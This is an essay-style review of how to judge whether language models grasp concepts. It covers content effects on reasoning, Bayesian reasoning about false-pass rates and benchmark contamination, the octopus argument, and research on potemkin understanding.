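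One task used syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The solver judges whether the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An example is "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore some diamonds are transparent things." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the transparent gems might all be other gems. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

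A solver who relies on belief will do well when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable one, and badly when belief and logic conflict. The regression tables in the 2022 preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, imply the following accuracies for three of the models. Guessing would give 50%.

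| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

When belief and logic conflicted, PaLM 2-M did much worse than guessing, so it must often have judged whether the conclusion was believable instead of whether the argument was valid. People were also significantly more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Syllogisms that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, even after the researchers accounted for the effect of belief.

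In the new version of Wason's task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would give the right pair about 17% of the time. People as a whole did no better than chance. Among the slowest, who spent more than 80 seconds, about 38% solved the problem when the rule was realistic, such as one requiring skydivers to have a parachute, and about 16% when it was arbitrary. A bonus of 50 pence for a right answer made little difference. The larger models generally did better than people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

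Belief didn't always cause mistakes. On a much simpler task, people and models had to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are..." with either "bigger than seas" or "smaller than seas". Both were nearly always right, even when the right answer was absurd.

Lampinen and colleagues note that some critics have argued that models aren't really reasoning because they do better with familiar material or rely on simple heuristics. People do these things too, so the same argument would show that people don't reason. The researchers suggest instead that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content in both people and models. This is a good reply to those critics, but it doesn't show that content affects people and models for the same reason. The researchers say that models may have copied human mistakes from human writing, or may have learned to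 rely on what is usually true because it helps them predict text, much as it helps people in everyday life.

People and models also differed on Wason's task. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned, like the D and the 3, whereas the models more often chose a card that the rule didn't apply to, like the F. The preprint also reports results for rules made by shuffling the parts of the realistic ones, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models did well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did better on them than on the sensible rules, but people generally did poorly. The models appear to have benefited from familiar content even when the rule made no sense. All of these models are several generations old, so the percentages may be very different for newer ones.

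### Biases against models and in their favour

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for a bias he found in comparisons between people and animals. Millière and Rathkopf summarise it as a combination of human-centred definitions of psychological terms and an exaggerated view of human abilities. Someone who says that a model can't understand "if" because it fails to choose the 7 overestimates people, since most of them don't choose the 7 either. Giving people the same problems is a good way to avoid this mistake.

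There is nothing wrong with an ideal standard. Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on how many people think so, and a logic teacher is right to mark answers against the correct ones. But it would be unfair to hold models to this standard while holding people only to the human average. If fully grasping validity means being able to set aside whether a conclusion is believable, then most people grasp it only partially, and that seems an acceptable thing to say about them.

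Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to assume that if a model does as well as people by a different method, its method can't be general. In their example, a model that had learned a general algorithm for adding would be competent at addition even if no human added that way, whereas one that had only memorised sums would not be. They also warn against making the physical workings of the brain part of the definition of an ability, because a computer would then lack the ability by definition and no experiment could be relevant.

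Some objections to a model's method are legitimate by this test. The problem with Claude's rule about the second smallest colour code was that it so easily gives wrong answers, not that it was unlike a person's. Someone who dismisses Gemini's much more general rule for "outside" can more plausibly be accused of chauvinism. A sceptic can answer that charge by giving a case in which the concept gives the right answer and the model's method doesn't.

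People impressed by models are prone to the opposite bias, anthropomorphism, which means crediting models with human qualities without enough evidence. Fluent text encourages this. When a person explains a rule clearly, we usually infer that they understand it, because people find it hard to explain clearly what they don't understand. But a language model is trained to produce the kind of text people write, so its fluency is weaker evidence of understanding. Fluency is better evidence that a model has learned grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews research suggesting that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences.

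Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers are hard on models partly to counter anthropomorphism, which may be a more irresponsible error than being too hard on them. They argue that adding a second bias won't make anyone impartial. This seems right, because the two errors don't reliably cancel out. The same person could be too impressed by a model's explanation of "inside" and too quick to conclude that it lacks the concept when it draws the wrong grid.

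### Is the evidence really alike?

When we credit people with a concept because they passed a test, we also rely on what we already know about people. A British driving test puts the learner on the road for about forty minutes. We then let the new driver go out in snow, even if the examiner never saw them do it, because we have a long record of how people drive after passing and know that new drivers have much the same eyesight, reactions and fear of crashing as everyone else. We would learn much less from forty minutes with a driver of an unknown kind. School exams depend on similar knowledge, since a few questions can represent a whole subject only if people who answer them correctly rarely misunderstand the rest.

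Millière and Rathkopf argue that psychology experiments rely on many assumptions about how people typically work, and that we have no reason to take for granted that these also hold for models. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues similarly that we judge whether to trust other people partly by assuming that they share our motives and fears, and that almost none of these intuitions would help with an alien intelligence.

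However, a test can measure different things even in people who share the same biology. Luria's farmers had human brains, but problems that test reasoning in a classroom seem to have tested something else in their villages, perhaps the willingness to accept a premise for the sake of argument. Treating those problems as tests of reasoning assumed schooling that the farmers lacked. So the difficulty arises with people too, and we might overcome it for models by learning more about how they acquire their abilities and where they tend to fail.

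It is hard to deny that the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion, provided that we count all the evidence, including background knowledge. A temperature of 39°C is a fever in a person but can be normal in a cat, so someone who worries only about the person is applying the same standard of health to both, with different background knowledge about each. Similarly, we may need more tests of a model than of a person to be equally confident that each has learned a concept, depending on how likely each would be to pass without it.

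Background knowledge also explains why we excuse some of people's failures. If we excused every failure, no test result could be evidence that a person lacked a concept. We excuse failures on Wason's task because almost everyone who fails it has used "if" correctly thousands of times. When we have no other evidence, we are less forgiving. If a child fails a test on fractions, the teacher normally concludes that the child hasn't learned fractions yet.

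The mirror argument is therefore strongest when a model has a similar record of success outside the test. Current models have such a record with "if", because they couldn't write working software without handling conditionals correctly. If such a model chose the wrong card, it would be strange to conclude that it had no grasp of "if". But a model has no such record for a concept it has encountered only in the test, so the argument is much weaker in that case.

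The remaining premise, that the model has passed the same test, is rarely quite true. As Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, models have read far more than any person has. They wrote new rules for Wason's task, so a model is unlikely to have remembered the answers, but it may still have read many worked examples with the same structure. We wouldn't hold this against a student, since studying examples is a normal way to learn logic. But a model may have seen so many examples that it can answer new problems by their resemblance to old ones, while a student who had seen only a few would have needed the principle.

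For grammar, there is evidence against this worry. Millière reports that models can learn about sentence structure from about as much language as a child might plausibly hear. It is harder to draw conclusions about abstract reasoning from this result, because children pick up grammar without being taught, whereas even well-educated adults struggle with Wason's card task.

Test conditions also differ, even when researchers try hard to match them. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, people clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds before continuing. The models couldn't do this, because the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to complete answers. In the main analysis, they also corrected for how likely each answer was without the question. Without this correction, PaLM 2-L got more than 75% right on every main type of rule, including the arbitrary ones,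 while some other models did worse. People's scores involve no such choice, so it isn't obvious which of a model's scores to compare with theirs.

### Having a concept and having it as people do

The argument from equal treatment makes it easy to confuse whether a model has a concept with whether it has the concept in the way that people do. Someone who adds on an abacus follows a different procedure from someone who adds on paper, but both can add. To find out whether a model has a concept, we need to know whether it applies the concept correctly across varied and unfamiliar cases. To find out whether it has the concept in the way that people do, we also need to know whether it learns, reasons and makes mistakes as they do.

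Much of the evidence about whether models resemble people bears mainly on the second question. Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to be less confident on the syllogisms that people took longer to answer, but models and people made different mistakes on Wason's task. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, the psychologist Steven Pinker observes another difference, which is that baby-talk is very unlike the output of a partly trained GPT.

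A model could understand a concept without reasoning as people do, or the reverse. If it solved arbitrary versions of Wason's task far more reliably than people, this would be evidence that it reasons differently and has a better grasp of the rule. A model that had copied our mistakes from our writing might resemble us closely while understanding very little. In his reply to Alexander, Marcus doesn't think that a machine should get credit for making human errors, but he accepts that particular kinds of error can show whether it is a good model of human thinking.

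The right standard for a model depends on why we are testing it. A psychologist who hopes to learn from a model how children acquire the concept "same" needs the model to have that concept in roughly the way children do, but someone who wants the model to sort unfamiliar material correctly doesn't need that similarity. Millière and Rathkopf, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle, suggest using human abilities as a guide to what to look for in models, but not as a list of requirements.

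A model's resemblance to people can still be evidence that it has a concept. If we had good reason to think a model had learned "same" much as people do, we could use our experience of people to predict where it would succeed and fail, and a short test might be enough. A model without that resemblance might still have the concept, but we would have to check many things that we take for granted in a person.

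## How much a test result should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, shows how the same pass can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a model. It is easiest to use with odds. If there is a 75% chance that a model has a concept, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour. For a pass, the rule says:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

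likelihood ratio = P(pass, given the concept) / P(pass, given no concept)

P stands for probability. The denominator is the false-pass rate, the probability that a system without the concept passes the test. Inferring the concept from success means assuming that this rate is zero. If it is higher, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the concept but doesn't settle the question.

### One rule and two verdicts

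The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start by giving a person and a model each a 50% chance of having the concept, or odds of 1 to 1. Anyone who has the concept passes the test 90% of the time. A person without it passes only 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A pass therefore raises the odds that the person has the concept to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

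The model may have trained on similar items, so suppose it would pass 60% of the time without the concept. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the model also passes an independent new test with a false-pass rate of 10%. The ratio for this test is 9, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5. That is a probability of about 93%, roughly what the person reached after one test.

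This calculation doesn't depend on whether the test-taker is human. A student who had a leaked copy of the exam would deserve a false-pass rate of about 60%, like the model's, and a model facing material it couldn't have prepared for might deserve the person's 5%. The argument from equal treatment is correct that the same rule should apply to both, but applying it fairly means estimating the rates for each test-taker. Anyone who assigns a model a high false-pass rate should have a reason beyond its being a machine, such as a training set full of similar puzzles.

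We can update on a failure the same way, using the probabilities of failing instead of passing. Starting again from 50%, suppose the answer format is so awkward that half of those with the concept fail, along with 95% of those without it. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, so a failure lowers the probability only to about 34%. On the earlier test, where 10% of those with the concept failed, a failure would have lowered it to about 10%. A pass in the awkward format would still be good evidence, raising the probability to 91%.

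The format of a model's answers can substantially lower its score. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a model answered QBench-Video, a test about video quality and content, without the videos. The test's own marking program gave it 17.3%, but a program that could read all its answers gave it 50.8%. In 562 of 868 answers, the model put its chosen letter in brackets, which the first program didn't accept.

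The starting probability also matters, which is why we excuse many human failures. If we start out 99.9% sure that an adult has the concept "inside", we are still about 99% sure after they fail the person's test in the example.

Bayes' rule does forbid the common habit of counting a failure against a model while giving a pass no weight. The probability we hold before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities we would hold after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower our probability, a pass has to raise it, though perhaps by much less. In the example, the model had a 75% chance of passing its first test. A pass would have raised our probability from 50% to 60% and a failure would have lowered it to 20%, and 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

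### Estimating the false-pass rate

Testers have to estimate how often a model without the concept would pass the test. They can't simply use the rate for people without the concept, because models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. These failures, called potemkins, suggest that models can pass where people without the concept would fail. The likelihood of contamination is often the largest part of the estimate.

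Contamination makes a pass weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose a model without the concept would pass 95% of the time if it had trained on close copies of the items, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The 60% false-pass rate in the example then corresponds to a 59% chance of contamination. If a search of the training data cut that chance to 10%, the false-pass rate would fall to about 19%, and a pass would raise the probability that the model has the concept from 50% to 83%.

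The search has to look for more than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that look different from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure may be higher, because they searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first stage. No standard filter for removing test items caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A developer's assurance that it has filtered its training data should therefore lower our estimate of the false-pass rate only a little.

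Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so they have to rely on indirect signs of what it contained. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as rows of digits. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this helps models solve the puzzles, but they can't quantify how much. They kept the scored puzzles private, so the colour references suggest that the model was familiar with this kind of puzzle, but not necessarily with the answers.

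Writing fresh items prevents a model from remembering the answers, but training on similar ones can still raise its score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy stayed at around 28% on TrueDetective, a related test. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed reworded problems into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP, a set of programming problems, in Olmo 3's own data. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than after the same training without the reworded problems.

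These gains suggest that a new item of a familiar kind may lower the false-pass rate less than its author hopes. The models may still have learned something general. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, its score on a different programming test rose from 55% to 67%.

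### Testing systems that can't have the ability

The most direct method is to give the test to a system that certainly lacks the ability and see how well it does. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models that had access to the images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model couldn't read X-rays, so all its right answers were false passes. The same score from a radiologist would still be evidence that they can read X-rays, because radiologists aren't trained on the patterns in ReXVQA's questions.

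In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes that designers run this kind of check before releasing a test. In a trial on VSI-Bench, a test that uses images, a model given no images scored 44.7% before the paper's method removed guessable questions and 32.0% afterwards.

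However, a high score without the question can still reflect real skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models sometimes infer the missing question from the answer options and then answer it, which may require the skill being tested.

These checks concern vision and factual knowledge, but a tester could run a similar check on ConceptARC by hiding the worked pairs and showing only the test grid. If a model still drew the right answer, it couldn't have inferred the rule from the examples. A tester would find puzzles whose answer is just a copy of the test grid this way.

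A solver with little that we would call abstract reasoning could get a fair number of the original ARC puzzles right. A 2020 competition gives a rough estimate of how many. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful programs worked by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the example pairs. The 49% overstates what any single program could do. The programs also arguably had some of the relevant concepts, since a programmer who supplies an operation for reflecting a shape has put something of the concept into the program.

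For the interactive environments in *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) aimed to accept a level only if a player choosing actions at random would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It tolerated lucky wins on the easy opening levels, one of which a random player had a 1 in 355 chance of solving. This limit is little guide to how often a model trained on thousands of similar games would pass without the concept, and partly for that reason the foundation deliberately made the private environments unlike the public ones. The false-pass rate depends on what kind of solver without the concept is taking the test, so the tester has to consider which kind the model might plausibly be.

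### Why similar tests add less than they seem to

Repeating a weak test can provide strong evidence. If each pass multiplies the odds that a model has the concept by 1.5, ten passes would multiply them by about 58, raising the probability from 50% to 98%. This calculation is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that among models without the concept, those that pass one test are no more likely than the others to pass the next, and that the same is true among models with the concept.

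Suppose instead that 60% of models without the concept have learned a shortcut that works on all ten tests, while the other 40% always fail. The first pass rules out the 40%. Any remaining model without the concept will also pass the other nine tests, so those passes give us no further evidence, and our confidence that the model has the concept should stay at 60%. Olmo 3's results on MuSR look like this case, since training on one half of the problems helped just as much on the other half.

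For a second test, the false-pass rate that matters is therefore the rate among models that have already passed the first. A tester can lower this rate by changing whatever the suspected shortcut relies on. Adding twenty puzzles by the same designers in the same format may hardly lower it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score on a related test from another source, on which the model can score above chance.

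We should be just as cautious about repeated failures. If GPT-4 failed one letter-string puzzle because it couldn't count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, it would probably fail nine similar puzzles for the same reason. Those ten failures would be much stronger evidence that it couldn't count the positions than that it lacked the concept of "next".

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Some critics of language models think that even an impressive performance should count for very little. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case for this in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which involves things outside language. A model trained only to predict text gets only the expressions, so they conclude that it has no way to learn meaning, however much text it is trained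 on.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, though it has never seen anything the two talk about. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, the octopus sends back a compliment that followed similar messages in the past, which she takes as a sensible reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

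Bender and Koller also cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then added items that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

In terms of Bayes' rule, this argument implies a very low starting probability that a text-only model understands, and a very high probability that a model without understanding would pass a test of small talk. That second probability is hard to dispute, because the woman on the island supplied most of the meaning she found in the octopus's compliment. But Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so if such a system passed one, that would be evidence against their view.

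### Rushing's argument

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes to Bender and Koller, and to Gary Marcus, the stricter rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system unless we have a theoretical reason to expect the ability. The reason would be a feature of the system, such as symbol grounding (a connection between its words and the things they refer to). Rushing accepts that people see minds too readily, the error the rule is meant to correct, but argues that the rule has an absurd consequence.

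Let H be the claim that the system has the ability, E the claim that it succeeds on a test and A the claim that it has the theoretical feature. The bar in P(H | E) means "given". Rushing breaks the rule into four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success by itself tells us nothing about the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, success is evidence of the ability.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If the feature is absent, failure is evidence against the ability.
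4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). The feature strengthens the case that success makes.

If success tells us nothing, neither does failure, so P(H | E) = P(H | not E). Each side is a weighted average over systems with the feature and systems without it. For success:

P(H | E) = P(H | E, A) × P(A | E) + P(H | E, not A) × P(not A | E)

The formula for failure is the same with "not E" in place of E. The ability is more probable after success than after failure, both in systems with the feature (condition 2) and in systems without it (condition 3). By condition 4, among systems that succeed, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability. So if success made the feature more probable, or left its probability unchanged, the average would be higher after success than after failure. But the two averages are equal, so success must make the feature less probable, and failure must make it more probable.

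Some invented numbers show how this happens.

| | Ability, if the feature is present | Ability, if it is absent | Probability of the feature | Ability overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After success | 80% | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| After failure | 60% | 10% | 60% | 40% |

Success raises the probability of the ability in both kinds of system, so the overall probability can stay at 40% only if the feature becomes less likely after success. Rushing points out that we would then have to think a bin more likely to have grounded symbols when it doesn't answer our questions, and a student less likely to have them when he does. Yet the critics believe the feature helps to produce the ability, which produces the behaviour. Rushing considers giving up condition 2, 3 or 4 instead, but finds the results just as strange, so he rejects condition 1.

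The derivation is sound, but it counts less against Bender and Koller than against the rule. Someone who is certain that a text-only system lacks grounding will remain certain whatever the system does, so failure can't make grounding more probable. Bender and Koller also refer to a sufficiently sensitive test, which is hard to reconcile with condition 1. The argument works best against someone who accepts that a model might have the feature but refuses to learn anything from the model's behaviour.

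### Does the view survive as a low prior?

A more moderate critic could say that success is very little evidence, rather than none. Rushing thinks that, in that case, either failure will usually still support the feature or we have to believe that sophisticated behaviour is extremely common. He shows that success can support the feature only if behaviour makes little difference to the probability of the ability among systems with the feature, among those without it, or both, and he doubts that many cases will be like this.

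Bender and Koller think that a system without grounding doesn't understand, however well it behaves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has grounding, and that grounded models nearly always understand while ungrounded ones almost never do. Suppose also that grounded models pass the test 90% of the time and ungrounded ones 60%. A pass then raises the probability of grounding to about 1.5%, and raises the probability of understanding by about the same amount. This is very little evidence, but it does favor understanding, and the result doesn't depend on nearly all models passing. Rushing measures evidence by the change in probability, which can be tiny when the starting probability is low, even if the likelihood ratio is well above 1.

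So the view is still defensible as a claim about low priors, but enough evidence from behaviour can overcome a low prior. Three independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the probability that a model understands the concept from 1% to 88%. Only a prior of zero would stay the same whatever the evidence, and justifying that prior requires an argument that understanding is impossible for the system in question.

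Bender and Koller offer such an argument only for systems trained purely to predict text. They say the argument doesn't apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension data, because those data give information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also accept that a system could get some grounding from pictures, or from the checks programmers write for their own code if it could recognise them as checks. Most current models have had some further training of this kind, so the argument alone doesn't justify a prior near zero for them.

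Rushing places Ellie Pavlick close to the moderate critics because she has written that we can learn little from a model's behaviour until we know how it works inside. But the passage he quotes is about whether language models can serve as models of human language, which is a separate question from whether they have an ability.

His own proposal is to judge each piece of behaviour by our best theories of what could have produced it, and to revise those theories when a system does something they implied was unlikely. Bender and Koller's bear example is a reasonable test case. They gave GPT-2 the woman's plea, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can generate sensible advice for her. A defender of the original argument could reply that the models' training data includes a great deal about bears, so the false-pass rate is higher than it looked in 2020.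 That may be true, but the defender should then name a test with a low false-pass rate before anyone tries it on the next model.

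## Why exams made for people can mislead about models

A short exam works on people only because those who pass it rarely misunderstand the rest of the subject. AI researchers have borrowed many such exams, including school-leaving and medical ones, to test language models. Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that these exams work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

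### Keystone sets

Their framework starts with the set X of every string of text relevant to a concept, such as all poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set of interpretations people can have, F_h, contains f* and every human misunderstanding of the concept.

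Nobody can compare a person's f with f* on every string. But if people misunderstand the concept in only a few ways, a few questions may be enough. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding gives the right answer to all of them.

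Suppose a haiku is any three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, and everyone who gets this wrong believes the pattern is either 5-8-5 or 7-5-7. Take the poem "Rain on the tin roof, / the old dog lifts up its head / and goes back to sleep." Anyone with the right idea of haiku will accept it, and anyone with either misunderstanding will reject it, so this one poem is a keystone set. A 5-8-5 poem would be a worse choice because only people who believe in 5-8-5 would wrongly accept it. People who believe in 7-5-7 would correctly reject it and pass the test.

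Now suppose a model counts tokens instead of syllables. A person wouldn't make this mistake, but a model might, because a program cuts text into tokens, which are words and parts of words, before a language model processes it. Every word in the poem about the dog has one syllable. If each is also one token, the model will count five, seven and five and accept the poem, despite having the wrong interpretation. Another haiku would expose the mistake: "Refrigerator / humming in the empty house / all summer alone." If each word is again one token, the model will count one, five and three.

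| Interpretation of "haiku" | Dog poem | Refrigerator poem |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 syllables (correct) | valid | valid |
| 5-8-5 syllables | not valid | not valid |
| 7-5-7 syllables | not valid | not valid |
| 5-7-5 tokens | valid | not valid |

The model's answer about the refrigerator poem is a potemkin, an error about a concept made by a system that correctly answered that concept's keystone set. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

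Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The main result is that a keystone set is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. This is because a model that passes has an interpretation in F_l, which must also be in F_h, and the only interpretation in F_h that passes is f*. The argument would still work if models could misunderstand in only some of the ways people can, since it only requires that F_l contain nothing outside F_h.

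A tester who had thought of the token-counting mistake could use the refrigerator poem, which exposes all the misunderstandings in the table. But people who write exams know much more about the mistakes students make than about the mistakes models make. A keystone set has a false-pass rate of zero among people, but we can't infer the rate among models from that.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

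Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using definitions as keystones, assuming that people who can clearly define a concept understand it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. These were 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Of the models' definitions, 94.2% were correct.

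The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples as genuine or not, wrote new examples that met extra conditions, and edited examples so that they would or wouldn't fit the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, but when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it used "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When questioned further, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

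The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Averaged over the models, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

The figure for classifying is easy to misread because it is double the actual error rate. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Each example had two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half the examples wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. Doubling makes sense if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, because half its guesses will be wrong and the doubled rate will be the share of questions it guessed. But a model can also be wrong because it has a mistaken idea, and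 then the doubled rate doesn't measure how often it guessed.

Halving the other two rates, for generating and editing, would be a mistake. The paper mentions scaling only for tasks where guessing gives 50%, and the detailed results confirm that these two rates were not scaled. For example, Gemini 2.0's editing rate for psychological biases was 0.09, which is one error in eleven answers. If that figure had been doubled, the actual count would have been half an error, which is impossible.

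The next table gives the plain error rates in each field, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at writing them. Some of the writing tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To write an example, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs so that exactly the required number of outcomes were optimal, usually without repeating a number. A person who understood the concept might still need several attempts on paper. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall editing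 rate mostly reflects that field.

With psychological biases, the models had more trouble classifying examples than writing them. They classified Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. If people who understood the biases always agreed about such posts, one psychologist would have been enough, so some of the models' 35% failure rate may be reasonable disagreement.

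### Do models contradict themselves?

A model that misjudges haiku might have a consistent but wrong idea of them, like a person who believes in 5-8-5, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then asked each model whether its own examples fit the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement between the two answers to get a score, so 1 means that a model judged its own examples no better than by guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, scored 0.03, or about five disagreements in 320 examples.

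The researchers conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept as well as wrong ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa similarly argues that models memorise countless rules and apply them as best they can, which usually looks intentional but is sometimes incoherent.

This fits GPT-4o better than it fits the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for incoherence, but it misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main experiment and failed 52% of the editing tasks. The scores don't show why. It may have consistently misinterpreted some concepts, or it may have written textbook examples that were easy to recognise and then struggled with the harder ones that people had written.

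Some contradictions also seem to come from errors in producing an example rather than in judging it. GPT-4o, for example, rhymed "soft" with "out" and then correctly judged that the words don't rhyme. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that in failures of this kind, models can state the right principle but can't reliably apply it. That would still be a serious limitation, and Zhang thinks it is built into the way these models work, but it differs from not knowing what a rhyme is.

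Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that needs no human markers. It starts from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions for each, answers them and grades its answers. It also puts a subtle error into each answer and grades the altered version. An unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. For instance, if a model marks its unaltered answer as wrong, either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. The procedure misses every case in which a model gives a wrong answer and approves it, so the researchers call the result a lower bound. The average was 0.62, again after doubling, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

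This shows that the models made many mistakes, but not necessarily about the concept. A model may have failed to put a real error into its answer, or overlooked one because it graded leniently. A grader that approved everything would score 1, so leniency could explain much of Gemini 2.0's 0.86. It might also explain how o3-mini scored 0.66 here even though it almost never contradicted itself about examples. And one right answer to a four-option question is a poor keystone, since a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

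### How would people have done?

The experiment's most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tests to people. Whether a definition is a keystone is a question about people, and there are reasons to doubt that it always is. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't apply them. Physics teachers often meet students who can recite Newton's first law but still think that a moving object needs a constant push. Many people know that sonnets use iambic pentameter but can't tell whether a given line scans. If so, defining a sonnet correctly isn't a keystone, and a model that can define sonnets but misjudges them is making a mistake that people also make.

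Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing the student understands it. So they simulated larger keystone sets, in which a model had to define a concept and correctly classify up to four examples. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it correctly answered ten more questions of the same kind. In the conference version, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with four added examples, which the researchers call a modest gain. But the standard is demanding, since a system that was right 91% of the time would answer all ten questions correctly only about 39% of the time.

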